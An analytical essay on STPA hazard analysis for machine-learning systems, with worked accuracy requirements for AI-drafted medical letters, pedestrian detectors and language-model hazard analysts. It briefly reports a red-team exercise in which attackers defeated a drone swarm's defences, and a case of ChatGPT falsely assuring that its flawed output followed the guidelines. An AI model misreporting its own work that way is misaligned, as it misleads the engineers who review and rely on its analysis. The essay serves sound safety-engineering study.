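The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that advises the US government on space programmes, has a tool for finding problems that affect several of its customers at once, such as a shortage of supplies at a launch base. Managers who deal with customers write weekly reports. One language model labels paragraphs with a negative tone as risks, and a second model compares these risks across customers. When the similarity score reaches 65%, the tool passes the risk to a person for review.

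*Application of Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to the Mission Assurance* (Crombie and Byrne, 2023) lists eight hazards in its STPA of this tool. Two of them are that the tool flags too many harmless paragraphs (false positives) and that it misses too many real risks (false negatives).

Suppose the managers write 1,000 paragraphs a week, and ten of them describe a real shared risk. The tool flags nine of the ten and 5% of the rest, so the reviewer receives about 59 paragraphs. If she has a day, she reads them all and finds the nine. If she has half an hour, she reads perhaps 15 and finds about two. The false positive rate is 5% in both cases but is too high only in the second. Crombie and Byrne's wording of the hazard leaves out the reviewer, so an analyst can't tell from it which case applies.

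She is also missing from the control loop meant to prevent the hazard. The loop's controller is the model's developer, who compares the false positive rate achieved in training with the required rate and tunes the model until it meets that rate. Nothing in the loop supplies the required rate. The developers of the Dutch sepsis model, by contrast, based their limit on alarm fatigue. Only one of the constraints that Crombie and Byrne list, the one on false negatives, mentions feedback from users.

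That constraint has a different fault. It sets a requirement on the true negative rate, which does not depend on false negatives at all. With TP and TN for true positives and negatives, and FP and FN for false ones:

true positive rate = TP / (TP + FN)

true negative rate = TN / (TN + FP)

A tool that flagged nothing would have a true negative rate of 100% but miss all ten risks. The slide may use this rate by mistake, since the constraint for a neighbouring hazard, that the tool overlooks an important risk, correctly uses the true positive rate. A developer who followed the slide would still tune the model for the wrong metric.

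*Integrating STPA with Large Language Models*, an undated essay about a household smoke alarm, words such a hazard better, as the alarm giving repeated unnecessary warnings that cause people to respond inappropriately, for instance by disconnecting it. The essay is only an illustration, but a designer can use its wording to find the limit, which is the number of unnecessary warnings after which people start disconnecting alarms.

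For the Aerospace tool, the hazard might be that the company's leaders do not learn of a shared risk in time to act. Too many false positives would then be one cause, because they would make a reviewer run out of time. A false negative would be another, unless the leaders heard about the problem from another source, such as readiness reviews. Crombie and Byrne do include one hazard that no improvement in accuracy could remove, that managers leave bad news out of their reports.

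The analysis has 13 control structures, 69 loss scenarios that involve unsafe control actions (UCAs) and 86 that do not, and it led to more than 100 proposed mitigations. The subtotals given for the 69 are 39, 19 and 25, which add up to 83. The 39 come from a template that applies the same three causes to every control structure. A template stops analysts from forgetting a category, but it also makes the total grow with the number of control structures, whether or not each scenario is plausible. The size of the list is therefore a poor guide to what the analysts may have missed.

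### A trail recommender with 1,159 hazards

Few developers of machine-learning products do any hazard analysis. To make it easier for them, *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) proposes a modified form of STPA in which a language model does part of the analysis. The running example is an app that recommends hiking trails, and the paper lists inaccurate information as one of the losses.

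STPA allows analysts to treat inaccuracy as a loss in itself, because the stakeholders decide what they find unacceptable. But this definition doesn't separate harmless inaccuracies from dangerous ones. If a hiking app gives the length of a 16-kilometre trail as 6 kilometres, somebody who reads this at home and never goes counts as having suffered the same loss as a hiker who is still on the ridge after dark without water. The definition also gives analysts no reason to consider correct information that does harm, as when the app accurately describes a quiet path to thousands of people on the same weekend and they wear it away.

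For a trail app, one hazard would be that a hiker is on a trail they can't finish safely with the daylight, water and skill they have. An incorrect trail length in the app could cause this, but so could a sudden storm even if the length is correct. If the app's owner is worried about its reputation, the loss is that hikers stop trusting the app, which only some errors would cause.

The second difficulty is the size of the analysis. Hong and colleagues identified 20 stakeholders, 145 losses (about seven per stakeholder) and 1,159 hazards (about eight per loss), then merged the hazards into 50. The entries multiply at each step, and the later steps of an STPA produce most of them. If every hazard led to two UCAs and every UCA to three loss scenarios, the 1,159 hazards would produce nearly 7,000 scenarios. At five minutes each, one person would need more than 14 working weeks to read them. The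 50 merged hazards would produce 300 scenarios, which would take 25 hours to read.

Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis quickly becomes unmanageable. Merging hazards makes it manageable, but whoever merges them largely decides what the analysis contains. On average, each merged hazard replaced 23 others. Most of those were probably the same danger in different words, but one might not have been. If a developer merges "the app recommends a trail closed by a rockfall" into "trail information is out of date", a weekly update would seem to deal with both, although a rockfall can close a trail the day after the update.

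The STPA handbook suggests grouping hazards once there are more than about seven to ten, so even 50 is a lot. Some of the additions are worthwhile because they come from considering people who never use the app, such as landowners and rescue teams. The rest are there because lengthening a list takes less effort than reading it, and language models have widened that gap.

### An analysis tested by attackers

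The SEI's fictional drone-swarm exercise tested an analysis in a rare way, by having a second team try to defeat it. The defenders used STPA-Sec, a version of STPA for security, to anticipate attacks and choose protections, and the attackers used a modified form of the same method.

In the study by Walsh and colleagues, a team of defenders and a team of attackers listed the same four losses, although the defenders put loss of life first and the attackers put loss of sensitive information first. The defenders missed only one of the hazards the attackers listed, a drone becoming uncontrollable.

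The defenders did much less well at predicting the attacks. The attackers came up with 21, of which 20 were relevant to the system. The defenders had not anticipated 11 of the 21, and 10 were at least partly successful. So a team can list nearly all the hazards and still miss about half of the ways an opponent would cause them. Several attacks did not depend on the vision model making a mistake, so testing its accuracy would not have revealed them.

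It is harder to say how much the analysis protected the drones, because Walsh and colleagues do not report how many of the successful attacks the defenders had anticipated. If all 10 successful attacks were among the 11 surprises, anticipating an attack was enough to stop it, but if the defenders had expected about five of them, anticipation made almost no difference.

The agreement on hazards is also weaker evidence than it looks, because both teams had used variants of one method and may have missed the same hazards. No team defended the same system with a different method, so the 11 surprises don't show that STPA did worse than an alternative would have. The system existed only on paper, and the outcome of at least one attack still needed a practical test.

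### An audit against SAE J3307

Unlike the drone team, some teams don't carry out the method. Since March 2025 there has been a standard to check them against, SAE J3307, from the engineering body SAE International. According to Vernacchia, who chaired the task force behind it, J3307 sets out objectives, activities and required deliverables for every sub-step of STPA, and the team must document each deliverable. It also covers management support, the role of an experienced facilitator, and a written implementation plan. A companion document, J3187, explains how to do the work. SAE International's *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025) lists contractual and regulatory compliance among the standard's uses, so a government can now require an STPA from a supplier and check whether it got one.

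One such check went badly. Thomas and Young (2026), in *Quality Control for Real-World STPA*, describe their audit of a multi-year, government-funded effort to apply STPA to an important information system. The engineers were talented and experienced, but the project was not producing what its sponsor expected, and the government had to decide whether to continue, change course or pause. The auditors reviewed the team's documents, interviewed staff and scored the work on 70 items:

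| Score | Meaning | Items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not addressed | 57 |
| 1 | Partially addressed | 10 |
| 2 | Mostly addressed | 1 |
| 3 | Fully addressed | 0 |
| – | Not applicable | 2 |

The team used STPA's vocabulary but skipped most of the activities that the standard requires, and several of those it completed lacked sufficient evidence. Thomas and Young attribute this partly to the team's lack of an experienced facilitator, formal STPA training and an implementation plan.

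Some of the zeros are unfair because the team did its analysis before SAE published the standard in March 2025. But using the terms without doing the steps would also have been a fault under the 2018 handbook. Published analyses of AI systems have milder forms of this fault, such as the missing contexts in the SEI's list and the missing control structure in the calendar agent's analysis.

The audit is not specifically about machine learning, but its main lesson for a machine-learning team is that a document full of losses, hazards and UCAs may contain very little analysis. Compliance with J3307 would be better evidence, though still incomplete. An auditor can confirm that a team documented its hazards and linked them to losses, but only someone who knows the work can see that "too many false positives" is of little use without a reviewer.

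Poole (2026), in *STPA Adoption in a Large Defence Organisation*, reports a very different verdict on a project that produced even less documentation. After 18 months of adopting STPA, the British submarine builder BAE Systems Submarines had no formal outputs, but Poole calls the effort one of the most valuable things the organisation has done. Both judgements could be right, since engineers may learn a good deal from arguing about a control structure they never finish. But a benefit that leaves no documents is very hard for anyone else to check, and it would earn few points under J3307.

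Thomas and Young contrast the failed effort with a US Air Force project that applied STPA before the flight test of an aircraft flown by AI. That team took a short course, worked with a facilitator, had assigned deliverables and regular reviews, and finished in one to two weeks. So the method can at least be practical for a system with a learned component. Thomas and Young also advise teams to present the most important findings to the people who can act on them, because long spreadsheets are not enough.

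### Language models as analysts

If experienced facilitators are scarce and the lists are long, a team may use a language model to identify hazards. The model then becomes part of a separate control structure, in which it proposes hazards, an engineer accepts or corrects them, and designers build to the resulting constraints. A spurious hazard wastes some of the engineer's time, but a missing one is more dangerous because it leads to no constraint or test and is hard to notice when reviewing the list. Doctors have the same difficulty noticing an allergy omitted from a machine-written note.

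In an early trial, described in *Using ChatGPT to do STPA*, Thomas (2024) gave ChatGPT the STPA handbook and asked for the losses and hazards of a telecommunications satellite. The first answer included "Thermal Control System Malfunction" and many similar entries, which are component failures that the handbook's wording rule excludes. When Thomas asked for hazards of the whole satellite, the answer put the word "satellite" in front of another component failure and included an assurance that it followed the guidelines. After 22 prompts and two hours, ChatGPT had produced two acceptable hazards and missed at least one that human analysts had found for satellites. Thomas estimates that a person new to STPA would need 20 to 30 minutes to learn this part of the method and another 10 to 20 minutes to do it.

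Those times are out of date because models have improved enormously since 2024. Thomas also used simple prompts on purpose, to match what other people were proposing. A short STPA of the trial itself remains more relevant. It treats the human facilitator as the controller and ChatGPT as the controlled process. One unsafe control action is that the facilitator accepts incorrect or incomplete results. This could happen because the results arrive faster than anyone can read them, or because the model correctly reproduces the handbook's list of common mistakes and the facilitator takes this as evidence that it has avoided them. Both could still happen with a better model, which makes fewer mistakes but also gives the facilitator less reason to look for them.

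#### Components that every query misses

Omissions are easier to measure on a narrower task. In *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document*, Chen and Fleming (2026) had models list the sensors, controllers and actuators in each of 100 patents. An analyst needs this list to draw a control structure. A single query found 65.6% of the components on average, and the combined answers to four differently worded queries found 92.1%.

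If each query finds a component with probability p, and the queries are independent, the chance that at least one of n queries finds it is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.656 and n = 4, this gives 98.6%. The measured figure is lower, so the queries were not independent in this sense, because some components are hard to find however one asks. Chen and Fleming attribute the levelling-off to the ambiguity of natural language. A fifth or sixth query would therefore help less than the formula implies.

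Their method also includes a checking stage, which uses votes from further queries to decide whether each proposed component belongs on the list. Because this stage only removes wrong entries, any component missing from the list stays missing, along with everything that would have followed from it. For example, if the model omits the glucose sensor from the description of an insulin pump, the finished analysis will have no scenario in which that sensor reads too high.

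#### A tool that analyses itself

The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* uses ordinary code to address part of this problem. The language model proposes losses, hazards and a control structure. The code then creates four slots for every control action, one for each type of UCA, and the model has to fill each slot or explain why that type does not apply. The model therefore can't skip a type, such as an action that comes too late.

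This guarantee covers only the control actions that the model has already listed. The researchers ran the tool on an emergency braking system, an infusion pump and a drone's landing controller, using models from five vendors. GPT-4o produced an average of 45 UCAs per system and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 183. With four slots for each action, these totals imply that GPT-4o listed about 11 control actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 about 46. Most of the difference therefore arose when the models drew the control structure, before the program that prevents omissions started.

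A longer list isn't necessarily better. When Claude Opus 4.8 analysed the tool itself, it filled all 156 slots and marked none as not applicable. But one of the tool's control actions is overriding a block on exporting a report, and it's hard to see how that could stop too soon or last too long. Some of the 156 entries are probably padding, which an engineer still has to read.

The study also compared a strong pair of models with a weak one. The researchers had written 21 principles for a good analysis and eight for the software around the model, such as keeping a log of every call. They then used a keyword search to count how many of these themes appeared when each pair analysed the tool:

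| Pair of models | Principles for the analysis (21) | Principles for the software (8) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 18 | 8 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | 12 | 3 |

A weaker model can miss most of a category of hazards that a stronger one finds completely, even with identical instructions. The keyword search is a crude measure, though, because it gives longer outputs higher scores. A wordier description of the same tool raised the weak pair's score on the second set from three to eight. Adding the 21 principles to the prompt raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2 on 20 requests designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as inventing a safety standard or skipping a type of UCA. A general list of principles about being helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference.

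No safety engineers analysed the same systems, so the study can't show whether the strong pair missed more than people would. According to the paper, the tool can still overlook hazards specific to a field and needs a qualified reviewer. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, did compare its own tool with experts, on one limited case from manufacturing. That tool, which retrieves documents and works in fixed stages, produced a better list of hazards than an off-the-shelf language model and took less of the experts' time than a traditional workshop, but the list was less complete than one by experts alone.

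Such comparisons matter because people miss things as well, as the drone team did with 11 of 21 attacks. A sensible arrangement would have the engineers write their own list of hazards before they see the model's, so that each can expose gaps in the other. If they start from the model's list, they are likely to edit what is there. They may also go wrong in the other direction and dismiss a real hazard because a machine proposed it. Thomas and Wagner (2026), in *Culture Clashes*, discuss this kind of unwarranted rejection alongside over-reliance. (This is not the Thomas of the satellite trial.)

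### What STPA's defenders reply

Defenders of STPA mainly respond to disappointing results by saying that the people involved did it badly. Thomas and Young say that without the audit, the sponsor might have concluded that STPA doesn't work. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, makes a similar complaint about published comparisons of STPA with HAZOP, a hazard and operability study in which a team searches a plant's design for deviations such as "no flow". She writes that the HAZOP teams are usually experts while the STPA teams are often beginners, and that the systems analysed are often very simple.

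This answer could excuse any failure, so it is reasonable only if someone can tell good STPA from bad without knowing how the project turned out. J3307 helps because an auditor can use it to score a team's work before anyone knows whether the team found the right hazards. In this audit, however, the sponsor was already dissatisfied. Thomas helped develop STPA and Young created STPA-Sec, so both also have an interest in blaming the execution. Even if they are right, STPA is a risky choice for a machine-learning team with no facilitator, because talented engineers can get it this wrong over several years.

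A stronger reply is that STPA has found real flaws that other methods missed. *Regulator Evaluations of STPA in Aviation* (vanHoudt and Thomas, 2025) describes a project in which aviation regulators learned STPA and applied it to systems that the authorities had already approved. One was software that shuts down an engine stuck at high thrust on the ground. The regulators found ways it could shut down both engines in flight, including when it wrongly determined that the aircraft had landed, the reverse of the Warsaw software's error. One flaw could take effect without any failure if a pilot moved the thrust levers faster than usual under certain conditions.

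A separate team collected in-service records of these systems. In 2016 and again in 2018, the software shut down both engines on an aircraft, without causing an accident. After the second event, maintenance staff could not find the problem because no component had failed. The flaws behind the shutdowns matched those the regulators had found without knowing about either event.

Leveson's best example is a fertiliser plant. Before it opened, an experienced HAZOP team recommended 436 actions but overlooked a missing valve cutoff that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team that knew nothing about the fire, and had less than half the people and time, identified the cause and the remedy.

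These are better tests than most, because the analysts did not know the answer. But the cases still favour STPA, because the older methods had already missed the flaws that mattered, so STPA could only match them or do better. Neither account reports how many of STPA's other warnings were not borne out, or examines whether the older methods caught flaws that STPA would have missed. Leveson acknowledges that very few scientific comparisons with HAZOP exist.

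Both cases also involve conventional control systems rather than learned models. In the regulators' survey, 87% agreed that STPA offers something beyond current practice for technologies such as increasingly autonomous systems. The respondents were specialists who had just spent time learning the method, and the percentages are consistent with a panel of only 16. A fairer test would give several teams the same machine-learning system before release, have each record its hazards using a different method, and later compare those records with what went wrong. But developers change such systems so often that the version that fails might not be the one the teams analysed.

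## Can accuracy be specified without the control structure?

A hazard analysis of a system that contains a model must eventually include an accuracy requirement for the model's developers to meet. The simplest requirement is a single figure, such as "correct in 99% of cases", which developers can test without knowing who will use the output. But this figure doesn't account for what people or programs do with the output.

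### Two models and 500 doses

Suppose a clinic uses a language model to draft 10,000 letters, and 5% of them state the dose of a medicine. A doctor reviews each draft and catches half of the wrong doses. A wrong dose that she misses may reach a patient, while the errors in the other letters are only a nuisance. The number of dangerous errors to expect is:

expected uncaught critical errors = N × q × e × (1 − d)

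N is the number of outputs, q is the share of them that are critical, e is the model's error rate on those, and d is the share of the critical errors that somebody catches. The clinic can choose between two models, whose error rates are invented here, unlike the measured rates for consultation notes:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate on the 9,500 routine drafts | 2% | 0.2% |
| Error rate on the 500 drafts with a dose | 0.2% | 4% |
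| All errors | 191 | 39 |
| Overall accuracy | 98.1% | 99.6% |
| Wrong doses | 1 | 20 |
| Wrong doses that the doctor misses | 0.5 | 10 |

Model B makes about a fifth as many errors as model A, but 20 times as many wrong doses get past the doctor. A clinic that required 99% accuracy would choose B and reject A. The doctor could not easily make up the difference by reviewing more carefully, because she would have to catch 97.5% of B's wrong doses to match A's 0.5. Even if she caught none of A's wrong doses, only one would get through.

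Overall accuracy also depends on the mix of letters. At a pain clinic where 60% of the letters state a dose, A would make 92 errors and B would make 248, so B would now be the less accurate model. The two models make the same number of errors when about 32% of the letters state a dose. For an office that never writes about medicines, B is better in every respect. A buyer therefore can't choose between them without knowing what the letters contain and who acts on them.

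### When the model and the reviewer err together

The formula is correct only if d is the share of this particular model's errors that the doctor catches. A clinic is more likely to have measured d by planting errors in drafts, and she may be better at catching planted errors than the model's own.

For example, suppose half of the letters with a dose follow a clear consultation, after which the doctor catches 90% of wrong doses. The other half follow a confusing consultation, in which the patient mentioned both an old dose and a new one, and the doctor catches only 10%. If the clinic plants errors evenly across both halves, it will find that she catches 50%. But the consultations that confuse the doctor probably confuse the model too. If all 20 of B's wrong doses are in the confusing half, 18 of them get through, instead of the 10 expected from the 50% rate.

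Leveson's introduction to the STPA handbook describes a similar problem in an aircraft. The manufacturer of its lithium-ion batteries had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The aircraft had a smoke removal system, but the battery malfunction also shut down the unit that powered it. Multiplying the probability of smoke by the probability that the removal system would fail, as if the two were independent, would have greatly underestimated the danger.

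STPA assigns no probabilities, so the formula is an addition to the method. Leveson leaves them out because she holds that a probability of failure makes sense only if failures are random events with a stable pattern, and that software and people don't meet this condition. She adds in *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* that risk assessments often assume that failures are independent and that operators will respond correctly. Her example is a Black Hawk helicopter whose official assessment rated the loss of displayed flight information as catastrophic but improbable. An STPA of the same helicopter found realistic ways the loss could happen.

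She proposes rating the strength of the controls instead of the likelihood. In one possible ranking, the strongest controls eliminate a cause through design, the next reduce how often it occurs, and the next detect it and limit its effects. The weakest rely on training and procedures alone. In the clinic, a program that copied the dose from the prescription would rank at the top.

Leveson's objection to probabilities is weaker for a language model than for conventional software. A conventional program usually gives the same result for the same input, so a flaw in it either affects a given case or doesn't. A model whose output is partly random has some probability of getting a particular dose wrong, which a clinic can estimate by counting errors. The objection still applies to the doctor, and to the mix of letters, which may be different next year. But the clinic needs estimates, even rough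 ones, to choose between A and B, because the same doctor would review both and a ranking of controls wouldn't distinguish them.

### Deriving a model's requirement from the system's

The clinic can also use the formula in reverse. If it will accept at most T uncaught wrong doses, the model's error rate on doses has to satisfy:

e ≤ T / (N × q × (1 − d))

With a limit of one uncaught wrong dose per 10,000 letters, the requirement varies more than tenfold between settings:

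| Setting | Letters with a dose | Wrong doses caught | Highest acceptable error rate on doses | Error-free test letters needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General clinic with review | 5% | 50% | 0.4% | 750 |
| General clinic without review | 5% | 0% | 0.2% | 1,500 |
| Pain clinic with review | 60% | 50% | 0.033% | 9,000 |

The last column shows how many letters containing a dose the model would have to draft, with no wrong doses, to demonstrate the required rate at 95% confidence. Model A meets the requirement in the general clinic, with or without review, but not in the pain clinic. Model B doesn't meet it anywhere in the table.

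Engineers at the University of York have turned this kind of derivation into a procedure called AMLAS. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, require developers to start from the safety requirements of the whole system. Their main example is a driverless car approaching a pedestrian crossing:

1. The car has to identify pedestrians at the crossing.
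2. When the car is 50 metres away, the object detection component must therefore identify people on or near the crossing, in their correct positions. This requirement would be the same whatever technology the component used.
3. The model draws a box around each person it detects. The box must be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the whole person.
4. The model must place the person within 5 pixels of their actual position and identify the presence of people with an accuracy of at least 0.93. It must do so in all the lighting conditions the car will meet and whatever the person's pose.

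The rest of the system affects these numbers. Developers may be able to set lower requirements for the model if a component that doesn't use machine learning can also detect people, or if a person supervises the model. In the second case, Hawkins and colleagues tell developers to allow for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. In cancer screening, the acceptable rates of true and false positives depend on how well human experts do the same task and how closely a clinician checks the result. Errors of the same kind can also differ in importance. Misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 mph is more dangerous than misreading it as 30 mph, but an accuracy score counts each as one error.

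Hawkins and colleagues do not show how a distance of 50 metres leads to an accuracy of 0.93. The missing step matters because two detectors that each detect people 93% of the time can pose different risks. A detector that misses each person in 7% of video frames, at random, will nearly always detect them a moment later. Another might miss the same 7% of people in every frame, perhaps those in dark clothes, so the car would never brake for them. AMLAS asks developers to validate their requirements through expert review or by simulating a system that meets them. A simulation could reveal the problem only if it included errors that persist from frame to frame.

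*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency braking system. It stresses that developers build the learned component and its safety case as part of developing a larger system.

#### Accurate outputs that contribute to hazards

AMLAS concentrates on how accurate a model has to be. Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, separate the limit for accuracy from the limit for safety, so an output can be inaccurate but safe, or accurate but unsafe. They classify hazardous outputs by whether they are accurate and whether developers could have expected them from the requirements and from testing:

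| | Accurate | With error |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | Lane-keeping software measures the distance to a lane marking that road workers have removed but that is still faintly visible | Sensor errors make a lane boundary seem further away than it is |
| Unexpected | A drone avoids an oncoming aircraft by banking left, which earned the highest reward in training, but the rules of the air require both aircraft to bank right | The model makes an error that testing did not reveal, perhaps because conditions have changed since training |

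Even if we call the lane-keeping software simply inaccurate, as we could the care-management score, its developers would have to know about the roadworks before they could decide what to compare its output with. Smith and colleagues say that the safety limit must come from the system as a whole, but they do not say how to calculate it.

#### From a confusion matrix to a probability of stopping

*Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) does this calculation for a very simple system. A car drives along a road divided into 65 cells, with a stretch of pavement beside cell 57. The car must stop at cell 56 if a pedestrian is on the pavement, and must not stop there if nobody is.

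They write these requirements in linear temporal logic, a notation for what must be true over a sequence of moments. The requirement not to stop needlessly is:

□ (pedestrian ∨ ¬(position = 56 ∧ speed = 0))

The box means "always", ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The formula means that at every moment, either there is a pedestrian or the car is not standing still at cell 56.

The classifier's performance comes from a confusion matrix, a table of how often it reports each class for each true class. In one matrix, when a pedestrian is present, the classifier reports a pedestrian with probability 10/15, some other object with probability 2/15, and an empty pavement with probability 3/15. The controller treats every report as correct. It speeds up if the classifier reports an empty pavement and slows to a crawl if the classifier reports an object, but it can change speed by only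 one cell per step.

To find the probability that the car moves from one state to another, Badithela and colleagues add up the probabilities of all the reports that would make the controller do so:

P(s → s′) = Σ C(y, x)

Here C(y, x) is the probability of report y when the truth is x, and the sum covers every report y that takes the car from state s to state s′. The sums are the transition probabilities of a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one. Standard software can calculate how likely the car is to meet each requirement.

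If the car never goes faster than one cell per step, only the last report before cell 56 matters, so it stops for the pedestrian with probability 10/15, or 67%. If it starts at ten cells per step, it has to slow down at every step to stop in time. Reports of a pedestrian or an object both slow it down during the first nine steps, but the last report has to be "pedestrian". The probability is then:

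(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 ≈ 0.09

With the same classifier, the car therefore stops 67% of the time at the lowest speed and 9% at the highest. Badithela and colleagues also varied precision and recall. With higher recall and lower precision, the car stopped more often for pedestrians but also more often when there was no pedestrian, so maximising either measure could not satisfy every requirement.

These figures only illustrate a method, because the confusion matrix is invented and nothing in the scene moves except the car. The calculation also assumes that errors at different steps are independent. If the classifier made one report and repeated it at every step, the car would stop 67% of the time at either speed. Calculating how often the car stops therefore requires knowing how errors persist over time, as well as the confusion matrix, the controller and the speed.

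### How well general scores predict driving

Real traffic has too many possible states to list like this. An alternative is to let a planner, the software that decides where the car should go, determine which detection errors matter. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, run a planner twice on the same scene, once with the true objects and once with the objects that the detector reports. Their score compares the two results:

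PKL = Σ D_KL( p(position | true objects) ‖ p(position | detected objects) )

The sum covers a series of moments over the next few seconds. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero if they are the same. An error counts only to the extent that it changes where the car is likely to go. A falsely detected car counts heavily if it is directly ahead, but may count for almost nothing if it is 30 metres behind. Average precision, a standard measure of detection, treats the two errors about equally. When the planner-based score and the standard ones ranked the severity of errors differently, people agreed with the planner-based score 79% of the time.

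Simpler measures use distance or the risk of collision. *Risk Ranked Recall* (2021) notes that a detector finding two of four objects has a recall of 0.5 even if it misses the two nearest. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats a missed object as safety-critical only if it is closer than the distance the car should keep from it.

A planner-based score also depends on the planner. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) warns that the same detections may score differently with another planner, so people should compare only scores from the same planner. A supplier that sells detectors to several car makers would need a separate score for each maker's planner.

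It might not need them. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, tested whether scores based on a planner predict driving better than general ones. They put 16 detectors into the same simulated car and drove it along 36 routes with heavy traffic. They then calculated how closely each score correlated with a driving score, which combines progress along the route with penalties for collisions and traffic violations, and with the number of collisions alone:

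| Detection score | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes Detection Score, a general score designed for driving | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Change in the last point of the planned path | 0.703 | 0.653 |

The two planner-based scores, in the bottom rows, did worse than the general ones. Schreier and colleagues did not test the score that Philion and colleagues propose, but their results are still good evidence for specifying accuracy separately from the control structure. Models A and B are an extreme example, and these results suggest that a detector that is better overall is usually better where it matters. General scores are also much faster, taking about four minutes per detector compared with three days for the simulated driving.

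The correlations may be higher than they would be among finished products. The 16 detectors were eight designs, each tested halfway through training and at the end, so some were probably much worse than others. All 16 also used the same planner. A correlation can help a car maker choose the better of two detectors, but it doesn't show whether either is good enough.

Knowing something about the system also improved the prediction of collisions. When Schreier and colleagues gave nearby objects more weight in average precision, its correlation with collisions rose to 0.955. Its correlation with the driving score fell, partly because the new weighting favoured cautious cars that completed less of the route. The best measure of a detector therefore depended on whether the car maker cared more about collisions or about overall driving.

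### Average and consistent accuracy

Buyers of a language model may care more about how consistently it is right than about its average accuracy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

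Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one model had got wrong, so the results probably overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general. They also excluded tools and other software so that the results would reflect the model alone. A supplier could therefore publish figures like these without knowing anything about a customer's system.

Whether consistency makes a system safer depends on how the system uses the model. Suppose two models are each right 97% of the time on a single try. Model C always fails on the same 3% of questions, while model D has a 3% chance of failing on any question. Over four tries, C is right every time on 97% of questions and D on only 89%, so C is more consistent. But if the software asks each question three times and takes the majority answer, D's error rate falls to about 0.3%, as long as its errors are independent. C's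 stays at 3%, because it gives the same wrong answer each time. D is safer in this system, while C might suit a system in which people can learn which questions to avoid.

Neither figure measures the worst case, since four variants can't represent every way of asking a question. An average can also hide poor performance for a whole group of people. Hawkins and colleagues mention a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure whose training data came almost entirely from men (93.6%). If the test data had the same proportions, a high average score would be weak evidence that the model worked well for women, so a hospital that treats both men and women needs a separate figure for each.

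### Building to assumed requirements

The supplier of a general-purpose model can't know every system the model will become part of. Customers may use the same model to draft letters, search planning orders and answer questions about recipes. Philion and colleagues concede that it is hard to justify weighting some errors more than others when the task is unknown. If suppliers had to wait for a full control structure before specifying accuracy, they could never specify it for a general-purpose model.

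The car industry deals with this for components through ISO 26262, its standard for malfunctions, which allows a supplier to develop a "safety element out of context". For example, a chip maker that doesn't know which cars will contain its chip can assume that the chip must detect certain faults within a given time, and that the car will have a separate circuit to reset the chip if it stops responding. The chip maker designs and tests the chip on these assumptions and documents them. The car maker must then check that the assumptions hold in its own design. If they don't, the chip or the car has to be changed.

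The supplier of model A could write something similar:

> At most 0.2% of drafts that state a dose give a different dose from the one in the consultation transcript. This figure applies to English transcripts of consultations with adults. It assumes that a clinician who was present confirms every dose before anyone acts on it.

This is far more useful to a clinic than "98.1% accurate", because the clinic can put the 0.2% into the formula with its own values for q and d. The supplier does not need to know those values, but it did need to know that doses matter and that a clinician might check them, so it already had a rough control structure in mind. Model B's supplier might have measured only the overall quality of letters, in which case its documents would not include the 4% error rate on doses.

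This approach is harder to apply to language models than to chips. A chip has a fixed set of functions, but people can ask a general-purpose model to do almost any task that involves text, so its supplier can list error rates for only some uses. The supplier may also change the model, which could make the 0.2% figure out of date. A clinic should ask for a fixed version or repeat the tests after each update.

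The clinic may also stop meeting the assumptions. If it starts sending drafts straight to the pharmacy, the expected number of uncaught wrong doses doubles, from 0.5 to 1 with model A and from 10 to 20 with model B, although neither model has changed. Leveson writes that the risk of a system in use depends heavily on how realistic its designers' assumptions are, how well the designers communicate them to users, and how rigorously people enforce them. A sentence in the supplier's documents communicates the assumption about the clinician but does not enforce it. Software that blocked each letter until a clinician had confirmed the dose would partly enforce it.

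Recent work on AI risk also has trouble separating the model from its surroundings. *CENTRY* (2026), a framework for monitoring the risk of an AI system over time, divides the risk into shares for data, hardware and the model:

R ≈ R(data) + R(hardware) + R(model)

It presents this as a deliberately limited first approximation. Users can add terms for the deployment context, human oversight, external tools and the interactions between them. The interactions would be essential for the clinic's letters, because the doctor prevents 10 wrong doses with model B but only 0.5 with model A, so no fixed amount for oversight would be right for both.

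A supplier could set an accuracy requirement without knowing the customer's system by assuming the worst case, in which every output is critical and nobody checks any of them (q = 1 and d = 0). To allow at most one error in 10,000 outputs, it would have to keep the error rate for every kind of output at or below 0.01%. That is 40 times stricter than the general clinic's requirement, and the supplier would need about 30,000 error-free tests for each kind of output. If a model met this standard, a customer could limit the number of false outputs without describing a control structure. But the standard would rule out many models that are safe enough for a particular job, and customers would pay for accuracy they didn't need.

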